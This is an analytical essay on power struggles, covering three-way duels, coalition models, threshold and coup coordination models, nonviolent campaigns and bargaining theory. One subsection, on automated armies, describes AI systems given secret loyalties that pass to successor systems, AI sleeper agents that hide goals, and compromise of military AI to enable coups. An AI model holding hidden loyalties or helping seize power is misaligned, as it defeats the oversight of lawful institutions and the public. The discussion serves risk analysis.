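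The perfect shot should aim at the middling shot, who is the more dangerous opponent. The middling shot knows this and has to aim at the perfect shot first. As long as both are alive, nobody aims at the weak shot, whose best plan is to miss on purpose. If the weak shot kills the middling shot, the perfect shot kills the weak shot next. If the weak shot kills the perfect shot, the middling shot fires first in the duel that follows, and the weak shot survives only one time in seven.

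The middling shot then fires at the perfect shot and hits two times in three. That leaves a duel in which the weak shot fires first. If w is the weak shot's chance of winning it, then w = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3 × w), since the duel starts afresh when both miss, and w comes to 3/7. If the middling shot misses, the perfect shot kills him, and the weak shot has one try at the perfect shot before dying. The chances of survival are

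- weak shot: (2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63, or 40%
- middling shot: 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, or 38%
- perfect shot: 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, or 22%

The perfect marksman in this three-way duel is the most likely to die, even though all three play optimally. The weak marksman would have had only a 31% chance of surviving if he had aimed at the perfect one.

This ranking depends on the order of fire. If the perfect shot's turn comes before the middling shot's, he kills the middling shot immediately and then survives unless the weak shot hits him. That gives the perfect shot a 67% chance of survival and the weak shot 33%. The weak shot's place in the order makes no difference, because he wastes his first bullet. If a fair coin decides which of the other two fires first, the perfect shot has the best chance of survival at 44%, compared with 37% for the weak shot and 19% for the middling shot. But if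 all three fire at the same time and each aims at his most dangerous opponent, the weak shot survives 78% of the time and the perfect shot only 15%.

A strong faction therefore has good reason to want to move first, and holding office often lets it do so. A president who can arrest a rival general immediately is in the position of a perfect shot who fires first. A strong party outside government may have to wait while its rivals decide what to do about it.

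Three duellists who never miss would have no reason to fire, since whoever killed one opponent would be killed by the other. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, note that this makes three-way duels between good shots relatively stable. Unlike duellists, however, factions can form alliances.

### Which coalitions last

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models such alliances in settings such as juntas and ruling committees, where no court enforces a promise to share power. Each faction has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half the remaining power can permanently expel the rest, and the members of the final ruling coalition share the benefits in proportion to their power. Every faction looks ahead, so none joins a purge that will end in its own removal.

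The model rests on four axioms about the final ruling coalition:

1. It exists, and all its members come from the original factions.
2. It holds more than half of the total power.
3. It is self-enforcing, which means that no subgroup is both able to expel the rest and stable once it has done so.
4. If several coalitions meet these conditions, the one with the least total power rules, because its members get the largest shares.

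A coalition of one faction is always self-enforcing, but a coalition of two with unequal power never is, because the stronger member holds more than half of their combined power and can expel the other. A coalition of three is self-enforcing if no member is stronger than the other two together and no two members are equally strong.

With powers of 3, 4 and 5, all three factions rule together. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be next, so it refuses. Distrust between possible partners protects the faction they might have attacked. The table adds some larger groups:

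| Powers of the factions | Who rules in the end |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 alone |
| 3, 7, 11, 20 | All four |
| 3, 8, 10, 20 | 3, 8 and 10 |

In the second row, the newcomer is twice as strong as anyone else. Its rivals have 12 units together, which is enough to expel it, and they already form a stable group. None of them would side with the newcomer, because the newcomer would be stronger than all its partners combined. It therefore gets nothing despite holding 45% of all the power, although it would get everything if it had 13 units, which would be 52%.

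The last two rows differ by a single unit, which has moved from the faction with 11 to the one with 7. The strongest has 20 in both cases. Polborn and Polborn use the first case to show how four factions can be stable. The three weaker ones could expel the strongest, but then the faction with 11 would be stronger than the other two together and would expel them. In the second case, that faction has only 10, so the other two can trust it and the three expel the strongest.

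In these results, the numbers, not skill or luck, determine who rules, so step 3 of the original argument holds even for the single case. But step 4 does not follow, because the other factions may expel those that were already strong.

A faction can even gain by weakening itself. Polborn and Polborn mention an extension by Fan (2019), in which factions can destroy some of their own power to make a promised alliance credible. If the faction with 10 units, which faced rivals with 3, 4 and 5, destroys 5 of its own, it becomes equal to the strongest rival, and neither can expel the other. Together they hold 10 of the 17 units left. They form the weakest stable coalition with a majority, so they rule, and the weakened faction gets half the benefits instead of nothing. The example depends on an exact tie, because in this model a partner with even slightly more power could expel the other.

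The penalty for losing also matters. Polborn and Polborn describe a model by Niou and Ordeshook in which a winning coalition can take part of a victim's resources without eliminating it. In that model, an arrangement is stable only if one faction holds exactly half of all resources.

### What chance does to a junta

In the model of Acemoglu and his co-authors, the larger group always wins. Polborn and Polborn replaced this with odds. If attackers with joint strength a fight defenders with joint strength d, the attackers win with probability

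aᵐ ÷ (aᵐ + dᵐ)

where m again measures decisiveness. Polborn and Polborn also let one faction start a fight without first agreeing on it with a partner. The third faction can then join either side or wait.

They found that two factions can't share power for long. If m is above 1, the stronger of the last two always prefers to attack. A faction that joins an alliance of two against one therefore has to win twice, first with its partner and then against it.

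Suppose three factions have powers of 3, 4 and 5. While there is peace, they divide the benefits in those proportions. When m is 2, the middle faction would like the weakest to help it attack the strongest. Together they would win 66% of the time, but the weakest would then beat its partner only 36% of the time. Its chance of ending up in power would be 24%, slightly less than its 25% share in peace, so it declines. However, the strongest and middle factions can agree to attack the weakest, which they would defeat 90% of the time. Both would gain on average, even though they would fight each other afterwards.

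When m is 8, the bigger group nearly always wins. The weakest faction would again refuse to join a planned attack on the strongest, because its partner would almost certainly destroy it afterwards. But the middle faction can end the peace by attacking the strongest alone, and whoever wins will turn on the weakest next. The weakest then has a chance of under 3% if it waits and about 9% if it joins the attack, so it joins, although peace would have been far better for it.

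| | Strongest (5) | Middle (4) | Weakest (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| m = 2: strongest and middle attack weakest | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| m = 8: middle attacks strongest, weakest joins | 6% | 85% | 9% |

The earlier conclusion about chance, that less of it helps the stronger side, applies to fights between two sides. With three factions, advisers who removed most of the luck could turn the strongest from the likely winner into the likely victim, because the other two could then rely on their combined strength.

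The strongest faction is safer when it is stronger than the other two combined. It then prefers to attack both at once, for any m above 1. When all three are almost equal, two will always agree to attack the third. Peace lasts only for some intermediate values of m, and only if the three differ substantially in power. Polborn and Polborn add that no particular order of moves would produce more stable cases.

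They built the model with the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in mind. Few observers in 1924 would have called Stalin the most powerful man in the Politburo. He first joined Kamenev and Zinoviev to stop Trotsky, whom many saw as Lenin's heir. He then removed those two with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, while Trotsky stayed out of the fight. He removed Trotsky next and finally turned on his remaining allies.

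In a model with chance, a faction may play well and still join an ally who later attacks it, because the odds were acceptable when it joined. The fate of Kamenev and Zinoviev therefore does not show that they had bad advice.

The model leaves out the costs of war and the leaders' dislike of risk. Polborn and Polborn expect a dislike of risk to make peace more likely. They are less sure about the effect of costs, which might keep two survivors from fighting each other and so make it safer to join in expelling a third. Factions in the model also can't pay each other to stay out of a fight. In the example with m at 8, the strongest faction would have paid the weakest a good deal to stay out.

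### When two beat three

Members of a coalition may also lose by belonging to the larger side. In a simple example from the discussion of Taylor's Theorem 2, which guarantees some large coalitions a share of the prize, five players each choose red or blue. Each player who chose the more common colour pays 1 unit, and the other players split the total equally.

Suppose two of the players form an alliance and choose different colours, while the other three form a rival alliance. If all three choose blue, there are four blues and one red. The red player collects 4 units and their partner pays 1, so the pair gains 3. If two of the three choose blue and one chooses red, there are three blues and two reds. Each red player collects 1.5 units and the pair's blue player pays 1, so the pair gains 0.5. The other combinations are the same with the colours swapped. The three lose every time, even if they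 see the pair's choices before making their own.

The coalition of three can copy the pair's plan with only two of its members, so the third has no partner and has to pay. With seven players, a coalition of four beats a coalition of three because the four divide into two pairs, while the three leave one player without a partner. In this game, having an even number of members matters more than having a majority.

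The game also shows that Taylor's guarantee can't be improved. To turn the results into shares of a prize, we add 1 to each player's result and divide by 5. At best, the three lose half a unit between them, so they get (3 − 0.5) ÷ 5, or 50% of the prize, though they are 60% of the players. This is exactly the minimum guaranteed by Theorem 2. A majority therefore can't tell from its size alone whether it can get a proportional share.

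Two of the three can also avoid the loss they would share by staying together if they abandon the third. If they choose different colours and share their results only with each other, they gain half a unit, as the rival pair does, and the abandoned player loses one unit.

### Why the weak often fail to combine

These models may exaggerate the danger to the strongest, since in practice the weak often fail to unite. In international relations, balance-of-power theory predicts that states will form alliances or build up their own strength to stop any one state from dominating. William Wohlforth and colleagues tested this in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), using eight case studies that cover more than 2,000 years, mostly outside modern Europe. Their findings contradict any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. In ancient China, for example, the state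 of Qin had conquered its six main rivals, one after another, by 221 BC.

This is strong evidence that the weak can't count on one another, but weaker evidence about near-optimal play, because the rulers in these cases made mistakes. Wohlforth and his colleagues attribute the failures mainly to three problems, and better advice would help with some more than others.

Rulers often didn't know which of their neighbours was most dangerous until it was too late to act. Good advisers should help most with this, because they could compare armies, revenues and trends more accurately than any ancient court. Some doubt would remain, since the rising power would have an adviser too.

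Rulers also failed to copy the reforms that made a rival strong. Qin rewarded soldiers with rank and land for success in battle, which threatened the privileges of hereditary nobles. A king who accepted advice to do the same might still have faced a court full of nobles who stood to lose from it. Better advice might help the king compensate or outmanoeuvre them, but the nobles would have advisers too.

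The third problem is free-riding, because each threatened faction would rather let another do the resisting. Suppose that three weaker factions face a takeover by the strongest, that any one of them could prevent it by giving up 4 units, and that preventing it is worth 10 units to each. If they can't agree on who should act and all follow the same plan, the only plan that none of them could improve on by changing its own behaviour is to act with a probability of about 37%. At that probability, acting and waiting are equally good for each of them. All three will then wait about 25% of the time, and the takeover will succeed. With six weaker factions, that happens about 33% of the time. No faction has made a mistake, so better planning by each one alone would not help. Advisers could help by settling whose turn it is to act, but each faction will prefer a plan in which another acts.

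The weak shot in the duel was a free-rider too. His plan worked because the middling shot had to fire at the perfect shot. If the middling shot could also have waited safely, the perfect shot would have been in much less danger.

Better advice would also help the strongest faction keep its rivals from uniting. In the example with powers of 3, 8, 10 and 20, the three weaker factions were about to expel the strongest. If the strongest can help the faction with 10 take one unit of power from the faction with 8, the three can no longer trust each other and all four stay in power. The best move for the strongest is therefore to build up its nearest rival, which a near-optimal adviser should recognise even though few human rulers would.

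The case studies are about states, and factions within a state can have less warning of an attack. A king can watch a neighbour's army gather over months, while a minister may learn of a plot only when the soldiers arrive. Timoneda used data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010 to test the theory that a failed coup gives the leader a brief opportunity to concentrate power at the expense of the ruling coalition. Failed assassinations by outsiders and the start of civil wars did not have this effect. A failed attempt by insiders to restrain a strong leader can therefore leave that leader stronger.

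Good advisers would warn plotters about the risk of a failed coup. Suppose a minister has a 20% share of power, which would rise to 50% if a coup succeeded and fall to zero if it failed. The minister should join only if the coup has more than a 40% chance of success. If plotters today tend to overrate their chances, better advice would lead to fewer coup attempts and a safer leader. If many potential plotters stay loyal only because they wrongly think they are alone, it would lead to more attempts. In either case, the attempts that still took place would be more likely to succeed, so a strong leader would have less chance of gaining from a failed one.

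## Whether force and legitimacy are fixed before the struggle

The coalition models give each faction a fixed amount of power, such as 3, 4 or 5 units. But a general with 5,000 soldiers can use only those who obey, and each soldier's choice depends partly on what the others seem likely to do. A soldier who refuses an order alone faces a court martial, but if the whole brigade refuses, no one is left to arrest them. Legitimacy can depend on expectations too, since officials who privately despise a ruler may keep carrying out orders as long as they think their colleagues will. If so, the struggle partly determines each side's force and legitimacy, and a count made beforehand may be badly wrong.

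### One person in a crowd

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) showed how much can depend on such expectations. In its example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

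If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, though the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

In general, let r be the share of the crowd now rioting and F(r) the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. At the next step

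new r = F(r)

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. If their standard deviation is 12 percentage points, the equation gives a riot that stops at about 4% of a large crowd. If it is 13, nearly everyone joins, because slightly more people have very low thresholds. A government that measured only the average willingness to riot would see no difference between these crowds.

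If uprisings were always this delicate, even a perfect adviser would struggle to predict them. But Granovetter assumed that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people make occasional mistakes. In their simulations, a person with threshold T who sees L% of the crowd rioting takes part with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

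where a higher m means fewer mistakes. With m at 0.2, people act against their thresholds only about 3% of the time on average. Yet a person with threshold 2 who sees one rioter now joins about 45% of the time, so a single missing person rarely stops the riot. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. Small mistakes could also start an uprising in a group where nobody had been willing to go first.

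Macy and Evtushenko did not test these simulations on real crowds. The results suggest that one person's courage matters less than Granovetter's example implies, and that the strength of feeling in the whole crowd matters more. This partly supports the structural argument, because much of that feeling exists before anyone breaks a window, but nobody can see it.

### Why revolutions surprise people

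The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who make them. People who fear a government hide what they think of it, which he called preference falsification. So each person knows their own grievance but sees only other people's public loyalty.

Suppose each of ten officials in a ministry will protest openly once a certain number of the others are protesting, and these thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. None will go first, so anyone assessing the ministry's loyalty would find nothing wrong. Then the police arrest the son of an official with threshold 1, and that official's threshold falls to 0. The official protests, each new protester meets the next official's threshold, and by the end of the week all ten are protesting.

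Kuran applied this account to Iran in 1979 and eastern Europe in 1989. He added that revolutions look inevitable afterwards because people no longer need to hide their old opposition, and some who had been content now pretend they weren't. This makes it hard for historians to work out how much support the old government had.

Even before the arrest, the government had little legitimacy in the ministry, since few officials believed in its right to rule. But officials obeyed it, and from outside their obedience looked like legitimacy. A defender of the structural argument can say that the hidden thresholds decided the outcome and that observers failed to measure them. But the arrest also mattered, and a government with better advice might not have made it.

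Good advisers could help both sides. A government might search private messages for hidden opposition, though people with equally good advisers would learn to write harmless ones. Opponents might collect promises to strike that take effect, and become public, only once 1,000 people have signed, so that nobody would have to go first. But citizens might not be able to trust whoever kept the list.

### Coups and the radio station

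The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that troop numbers often don't decide coups, even though soldiers carry them out, which should make them the easiest power struggles to predict by counting troops. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* describes his evidence, which includes coups around the world from 1950 to 2000 and hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. His data contain 471 attempts, of which 238 succeeded.

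Singh treated coups as coordination games, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. He rejected the common ideas that they are battles won by the stronger side or elections won by the more popular one. Officers don't want to fight their own army, and they especially don't want to be on the losing side. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They thought about their own interests and their soldiers' safety, and backed whoever seemed likely to win.

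Plotters therefore try to convince the army that they have already won. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report, explains how they can do this with a broadcast. They seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, avoiding wild claims such as that the whole country has always been on their side. Officers who hear no denial take the silence as confirmation and stay silent too. Unlike a private telephone call, a broadcast also lets each officer know that the others have probably heard the same announcement. Plotters can get the same effect by calling the top commanders together, announcing that everyone present has agreed, and waiting to see whether anyone objects.

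A minority can win this way. In Davidson's example, a plotter with a tenth of the army storms the main buildings and stops the key commanders from speaking. Most soldiers may prefer the old government, but they may accept the new one if they don't know that most others share their preference.

In the Soviet coup of August 1991, the same process defeated the side with more force. The plotters had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian leader who resisted them, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment.

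In Turkey in 2016, the plotters followed the approach Singh would have recommended: they took a major television station and announced that they were in charge. President Erdoğan responded through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that Singh's emphasis on a single broadcast is somewhat dated and that his dismissal of street protest needs reconsidering. The case still fits the broader idea of coordination, since the plotters failed to make everyone expect them to win.

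### What rank shows about position

Singh found that coups led by senior officers were more likely to succeed, and thought this was because seniority helps plotters shape what the rest of the army believes. Newer data allow a closer test. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) separated plotters by political position. They defined elite officer coups as those led by insiders such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff or members of a ruling junta, and combat officer coups as all others.

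| Coups, 1950 to 2017 | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 76% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 29% |

Elite officers led 40% of the attempts but nearly two-thirds of the successes. An officer's position did not always match his rank. Colonel Nasser's 1954 coup in Egypt counts as an elite coup because he already belonged to the ruling junta, while the 1952 coup counts as a combat officer coup even though a general took part. Albrecht and colleagues compared their data with another dataset and found that 40 of the elite coups included no general and 49 of the combat officer coups included at least one.

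This is good evidence that position, one of the resources in the structural argument, matters in coups. It is weaker evidence of how position matters, because a chief of staff can both influence what other officers expect and order more troops into the streets, and the success rates don't separate the two effects.

Plotters also choose when to act, which affects the success rates. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects their risks and rewards and is weak evidence about the governments they attack. Suppose taking power is worth 100 to any plotter and failure is worth nothing. A colonel whose present life is worth 30 will act once the chance of success reaches 30%. A defence minister whose present life is worth 75 will wait for 75%. Success rates would then differ about as much as they do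 in the table, even if the minister had no special influence over the army.

In Capozza's model, command, arms and closeness to the centre of power determine how much a plotter's support counts, and extra people add nothing. So Capozza disputes what the success rates measure but agrees with Singh that counting people is a poor way to predict a coup.

### Legitimacy that existed beforehand

Orbach objects that Singh leaves out important cases by starting in 1950 and draws seven of his eight detailed cases from one country. In two older coups, existing beliefs limited what either side could persuade the army to expect.

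In February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, killed several political and military leaders, and occupied much of the area. The army's leaders were divided, and in the first hours the rebels' sympathisers had more power than their opponents. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the coup and told his generals that if they didn't, he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Even the rebels regarded his authority as divine, so no important officer could go on supporting them.

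The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Some believed it while Hitler's fate was unclear. Once the radio announced that he had survived, the claim was no longer credible, because both sides thought soldiers would not follow their generals against him while he was alive.

Hitler and the emperor had legitimacy before the plotters moved, as the structural argument requires, but it worked through expectations, because each officer could use it to predict what the others would probably do. Neither case therefore fits a simple contrast between fixed resources and resources made during the struggle. When a ruler has this kind of legitimacy, rivals can do much less to change expectations. When nobody has it, as after several coups in quick succession, a radio announcement may matter more.

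### Several stable outcomes, or only one

If people want to do what others do, the same resources can produce opposite results. Suppose a government will fall if at least 40% of the army's units join a coup. An officer who joins a successful coup gains 1, one who joins a failed coup loses 3, and one who stays in barracks gets nothing either way. If every officer expects the others to stay, staying is best and the government survives, but if they all expect the others to join, joining is best and it falls. Both outcomes are stable, so an adviser who knew every officer's interests and every weapon in the country still could not predict which would occur.

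Global games can remove this ambiguity. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme developed the idea in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied it in 1998 to currency attacks, in which speculators sell a currency if they expect others to sell it. Here nobody knows exactly how strong the government is, and each person has a slightly different private estimate.

Some army officers may think the government is so weak that it will fall whatever anyone does, so they join the coup. Officers who think it is slightly stronger can count on them and join too. Other officers think the government is so strong that no coup could succeed, so they refuse, and officers who think it is slightly weaker expect this and refuse too. Both lines of reasoning continue step by step until they meet at a single estimate of the government's strength, below which officers join and above which they refuse.

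An officer exactly at the cut-off can't tell whether most colleagues have higher or lower estimates, and so treats every possible share of joiners as equally likely. If the coup needs a share θ, this officer sees a chance of 1 − θ that it will succeed. Joining and staying are equally good when

(1 − θ) × 1 = θ × 3

which gives θ = 25%. When private estimates are very accurate, the coup succeeds if it needs less than 25% of the army and fails if it needs more. At 40% it fails, and the other outcome is no longer stable.

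This supports the claim that resources decide even single cases, but only if resources include each side's power to reward and punish. Capozza points out that the winners of a coup purge the losers, so staying neutral is dangerous. Suppose an officer who stays out of a successful coup loses 2. Joining a successful coup then beats staying out by 3, and the cut-off rises to 50%. The coup that needs 40% of the army now succeeds, although neither side has gained soldiers or weapons. Capozza adds that cruelty helps plotters only up to a point, since few officers will join a junta that may later purge them.

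The result depends on private information. If everyone also sees the same public signal, and it is precise enough compared with their private estimates, both outcomes can become stable again. A broadcast is such a signal, which is one reason plotters and governments both want the radio station. AI advice could be another. If thousands of officers consult the same model and know that the others do too, its forecast that a coup will succeed may help the coup succeed. Separate advisers with different private information would have this effect to a lesser degree. Equal access to advice could therefore make force depend more on expectations than it does now.

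### Why nonviolent campaigns now fail more often

Unarmed movements depend the most on gaining power during the struggle, because they start without an army and win partly by persuading officials and soldiers to stop obeying orders. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth compared campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence between 1900 and 2019. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. If only armed force mattered, the nonviolent campaigns should have done worse.

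Nonviolent campaigns still succeed more often than violent ones, but their success rate has fallen. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) puts it at about 65% in the 1990s and under 34% since 2010. Violent campaigns since 2010 have succeeded about 8% of the time. In 2022, The New York Times reported that Chenoweth's data for the start of the 2020s suggested that protest movements' success rate had fallen further, to about one in six. That figure covers a short period and may change as unfinished campaigns end.

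One explanation is that governments learned as their opponents did. They now try to avoid massacres that bring more people onto the streets, and they infiltrate and divide movements instead. This would be important evidence for the four-step argument, since the weaker side would have lost ground as both sides became more skilled. But learning on both sides lowers movements' success rate only if governments learned more than their opponents or if the same improvement helped governments more.

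The success rate of violent campaigns fell even more steeply. Governments may therefore have become harder to overthrow by any method, perhaps through better surveillance or foreign support, without learning much about nonviolent movements. Chenoweth reports that average peak participation in these movements fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. The movements also came to rely more on marches and less on strikes, though strikes put more economic pressure on governments. Crowds may have shrunk because of the movements' own failures, or because governments learned to stop people from joining.

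The popularity of nonviolent methods could lower the success rate even if nobody learned anything. Suppose ten strong movements, each with a 60% chance of success, inspire twenty weaker ones with a 20% chance each. The expected number of successes rises from six to ten, but the expected success rate falls from 60% to 33%. Chenoweth's figures fit the idea that governments learned, but they don't show that this learning explains most of the decline.

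### Armies without soldiers

All these processes depend on people who might disobey. They would stop working if rulers replaced soldiers and officials with the loyal AI systems that Forethought warned of. Strikes and civil disobedience would be much less effective if AI could also do the strikers' work.

In the threshold model, a loyal automated system never joins a revolt, however many others do. Suppose an army has 100 equal units, 60 of them automated and loyal to the president, and a coup needs half the army. The coup will fail even if all 40 human units join it, and a radio announcement can't change this. The president's force is now close to a fixed stock, as the structural argument assumes, and the soldiers' opinion of the president hardly matters.

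Automation could also remove the protection that soldiers' loyalty gives mature democracies. Davidson told AXRP that, under current American law, it might be legal to program military robots to obey the president. He also mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so many parts of society refused to cooperate. A similar government might not need people's cooperation if AI could do their work.

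Automation would therefore strengthen steps 3 and 4, at least for incumbents who control the machines. It would matter most to a weak incumbent whose soldiers were about to desert. Such a president could use the advantages of office to build a dependable force of machines, although the human soldiers might act before the machines had fully replaced them.

But control of the machines may not be fixed in advance. A company executive could give them a secret loyalty before the army buys them. Forethought imagines an executive telling AI systems to build the same loyalty into their successors, which then design military robots. Researchers have already built AI "sleeper agents" that hide a goal until they can act on it. Hackers could also take control of the machines.

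Military robots' instructions may be unclear even without sabotage. Forethought describes a military that buys robots in a hurry and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. In a constitutional crisis, the head of state and a court may both demand the robots' obedience, and their training would determine whom they obey. This would still be a contest over loyalty, but it would take place mostly in procurement offices and software companies, before anyone else knew it had begun.

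An automated army can also change sides all at once. If a single system runs the whole army, a 5% chance that someone has secretly compromised it is a 5% chance of losing the whole army. Forethought recommends buying from several independent suppliers. With ten equal suppliers, each with the same 5% risk, the chance that a plotter controls more than half of the army falls to about three in a million, if the risks are independent.

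A plotter may need much less than half, however. Davidson thinks that secret control of 10% of the systems could be enough if the other 90% do nothing during a crisis. With ten suppliers, the chance that someone has compromised at least one is about 40%, so dividing the systems among them would make a coup easier if the remaining machines did nothing. It would protect the government only if those machines resisted illegal seizures of power. Programming them to resist creates another problem, because someone must decide in advance what counts as illegal, and a plotter will try to influence that decision.

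A ruler with an automated army would depend less on soldiers and more on the engineers, auditors and suppliers who can change the army's instructions. In Forethought's worst case, that dependence also disappears, because AI systems loyal to the ruler do the engineers' work.

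## Whether the strong or the incumbents gain when rivals can bargain

A president with a dependable automated army might never have to use it. If the president and the opposition both knew how likely each was to win a fight, they could agree on terms that reflected those odds and avoid the damage of fighting. Resources would then matter by shaping the terms, and luck would matter less because there would be no fight.

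### Why sides that agree on the odds should settle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight at all when war costs both sides something. His reasoning applies equally to factions. Suppose a prize is worth 1, the stronger side would win all of it with chance 0.7, and fighting costs each side 0.1. On average, a fight is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the stronger side and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the weaker. Any split that gives the stronger side between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore beats fighting for both. If the first side would win with chance p, and the two sides' costs are c₁ and c₂, the first side's share in an acceptable deal lies between

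p − c₁ and p + c₂

The result depends on three assumptions. Both sides know that there is one true chance of winning, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize as finely as they want. If they dislike risk, the range widens, because they prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble with the same average.

Equal advice would shift this range. In the earlier example, the government has 7 units of resources and the movement has 3, but the movement's better planning makes the fight even. With the same costs of fighting, the government can expect a negotiated share between 0.4 and 0.6. If both sides had the same adviser, the government's chance of winning would rise to 0.7 and the range would move to between 0.6 and 0.8. The movement would lose ground in the negotiations even if the two sides never fought.

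### Strength and office

Holding office doesn't by itself guarantee a large share. Suppose an incumbent holds 0.9 of the prize but would win a fight with chance 0.7. The challenger has only 0.1 and could expect 0.2 from fighting, after the costs, so the incumbent must concede at least another 0.1. An equally strong incumbent that holds 0.7 can keep it, because the challenger's 0.3 is more than it could expect from fighting. A president whose generals have deserted, and who would win with chance 0.2, can keep at most 0.3.

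Possession still matters inside the range. A side with a 0.7 chance of winning can keep 0.8 if it already has it, but if it had only 0.6, it would gain nothing by fighting for more. The gap of 0.2 equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting, so the more destructive a fight would be, the more the settlement depends on who held what beforehand. Acting first has a similar effect. In one of Fearon's models, one side takes what it wants and the other must accept this or fight, so the first side can take as much as 0.8 here.

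Beyond that margin, incumbents gain only as far as office makes them stronger. It can do so in several ways:

- **Command.** Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, report that plotters inside a government can use the state's own soldiers and equipment, while rebels have to build a private army.
- **Revenue.** Taxes pay the police and the party's friends. The gain is smaller where someone else controls spending, as the English Parliament did after 1688, when it voted budgets for one year at a time.
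- **Procedure.** Control of the agenda can win a larger share, as it did for the voter who had the last proposal.
- **Legal standing.** Banks, courts and foreign governments deal with the recognised government, and its opponents may be breaking the law merely by organising.

These advantages do not all belong to the head of government. A defence minister may have closer contact with the officers who command troops than the president does. Bargaining favours whoever would do well in a fight, which may be an incumbent, a minister or a movement in the streets. The bargaining argument therefore supports step 3 of the four-step argument better than step 4.

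### Hidden strength

Even if a deal that suits both sides nearly always exists, good planners can miss it. One reason is that each side knows things about itself that the other doesn't.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that a movement is weak and would win a fight with chance 0.3, and a 30% chance that it is strong and would win with chance 0.5. If fighting takes 0.1 from each side's payoff, a weak movement would accept a share of 0.2 and a strong one would demand 0.4. Offering 0.4 guarantees peace and leaves the government with 0.6. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 against a weak movement but has to fight a strong one, which is worth only 0.4 to it. The lower offer brings it 0.68 on average, so the government's best choice carries a 30% risk of fighting even though neither side makes a mistake.

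A strong movement could try to prevent this by announcing its strength, but a weak one would make the same announcement, so the government would learn nothing from it. Fearon points out that a signal persuades only if a weaker side would hesitate to send it. Calling supporters into the streets might be such a signal, but these signals often work because they risk starting the fight.

Japan had this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance at 50% if it attacked immediately. If we take the Russian estimate as 90% and keep the same costs, Japan would have wanted at least 0.4 of the prize and Russia at least 0.8, so no split would have satisfied both. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about these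 advantages, and explaining the planned attack would have helped Russia defeat it.

### Stakes that are hard to divide

Only one person can be president, so two factions seem unable to split the office 0.7 to 0.3 as they could ministries and money. Fearon doubted that such indivisible prizes explain many wars, because rivals can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions on other issues. They could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts.

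Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, took the idea of a lottery further. Suppose the two sides draw lots for the presidency, with a 0.7 chance for the stronger one. On average, the draw is worth 0.7 to the stronger side and 0.3 to the weaker, while a fight is worth 0.6 and 0.2, so both should prefer the draw. But whoever loses the draw gets nothing and could still expect 0.6 (if stronger) or 0.2 (if weaker) from fighting, so the loser has an incentive to reject the result. Powell therefore sees an indivisible prize as a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

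Elections under a working constitution ease the problem, because a party that expects to compete again in four years protects that chance by accepting defeat. If the winner is likely to cancel the next election, the loser has the same incentive to fight as someone who lost a drawing of lots but still has an army.

### Promises that won't hold

Commitment problems are worst when the balance of strength is about to shift. Suppose an incumbent and an opposition contest a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The winner of a war takes the whole prize in that period and any later one, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The incumbent would win a war with probability 0.9 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second, perhaps because young recruits are joining the opposition.

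If the incumbent fights now, it can expect (0.9 × 2) − 0.1 = 1.7. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize in the first period and 0.3 in the second, the most that the stronger challenger would leave it. That totals 1.3, so it fights.

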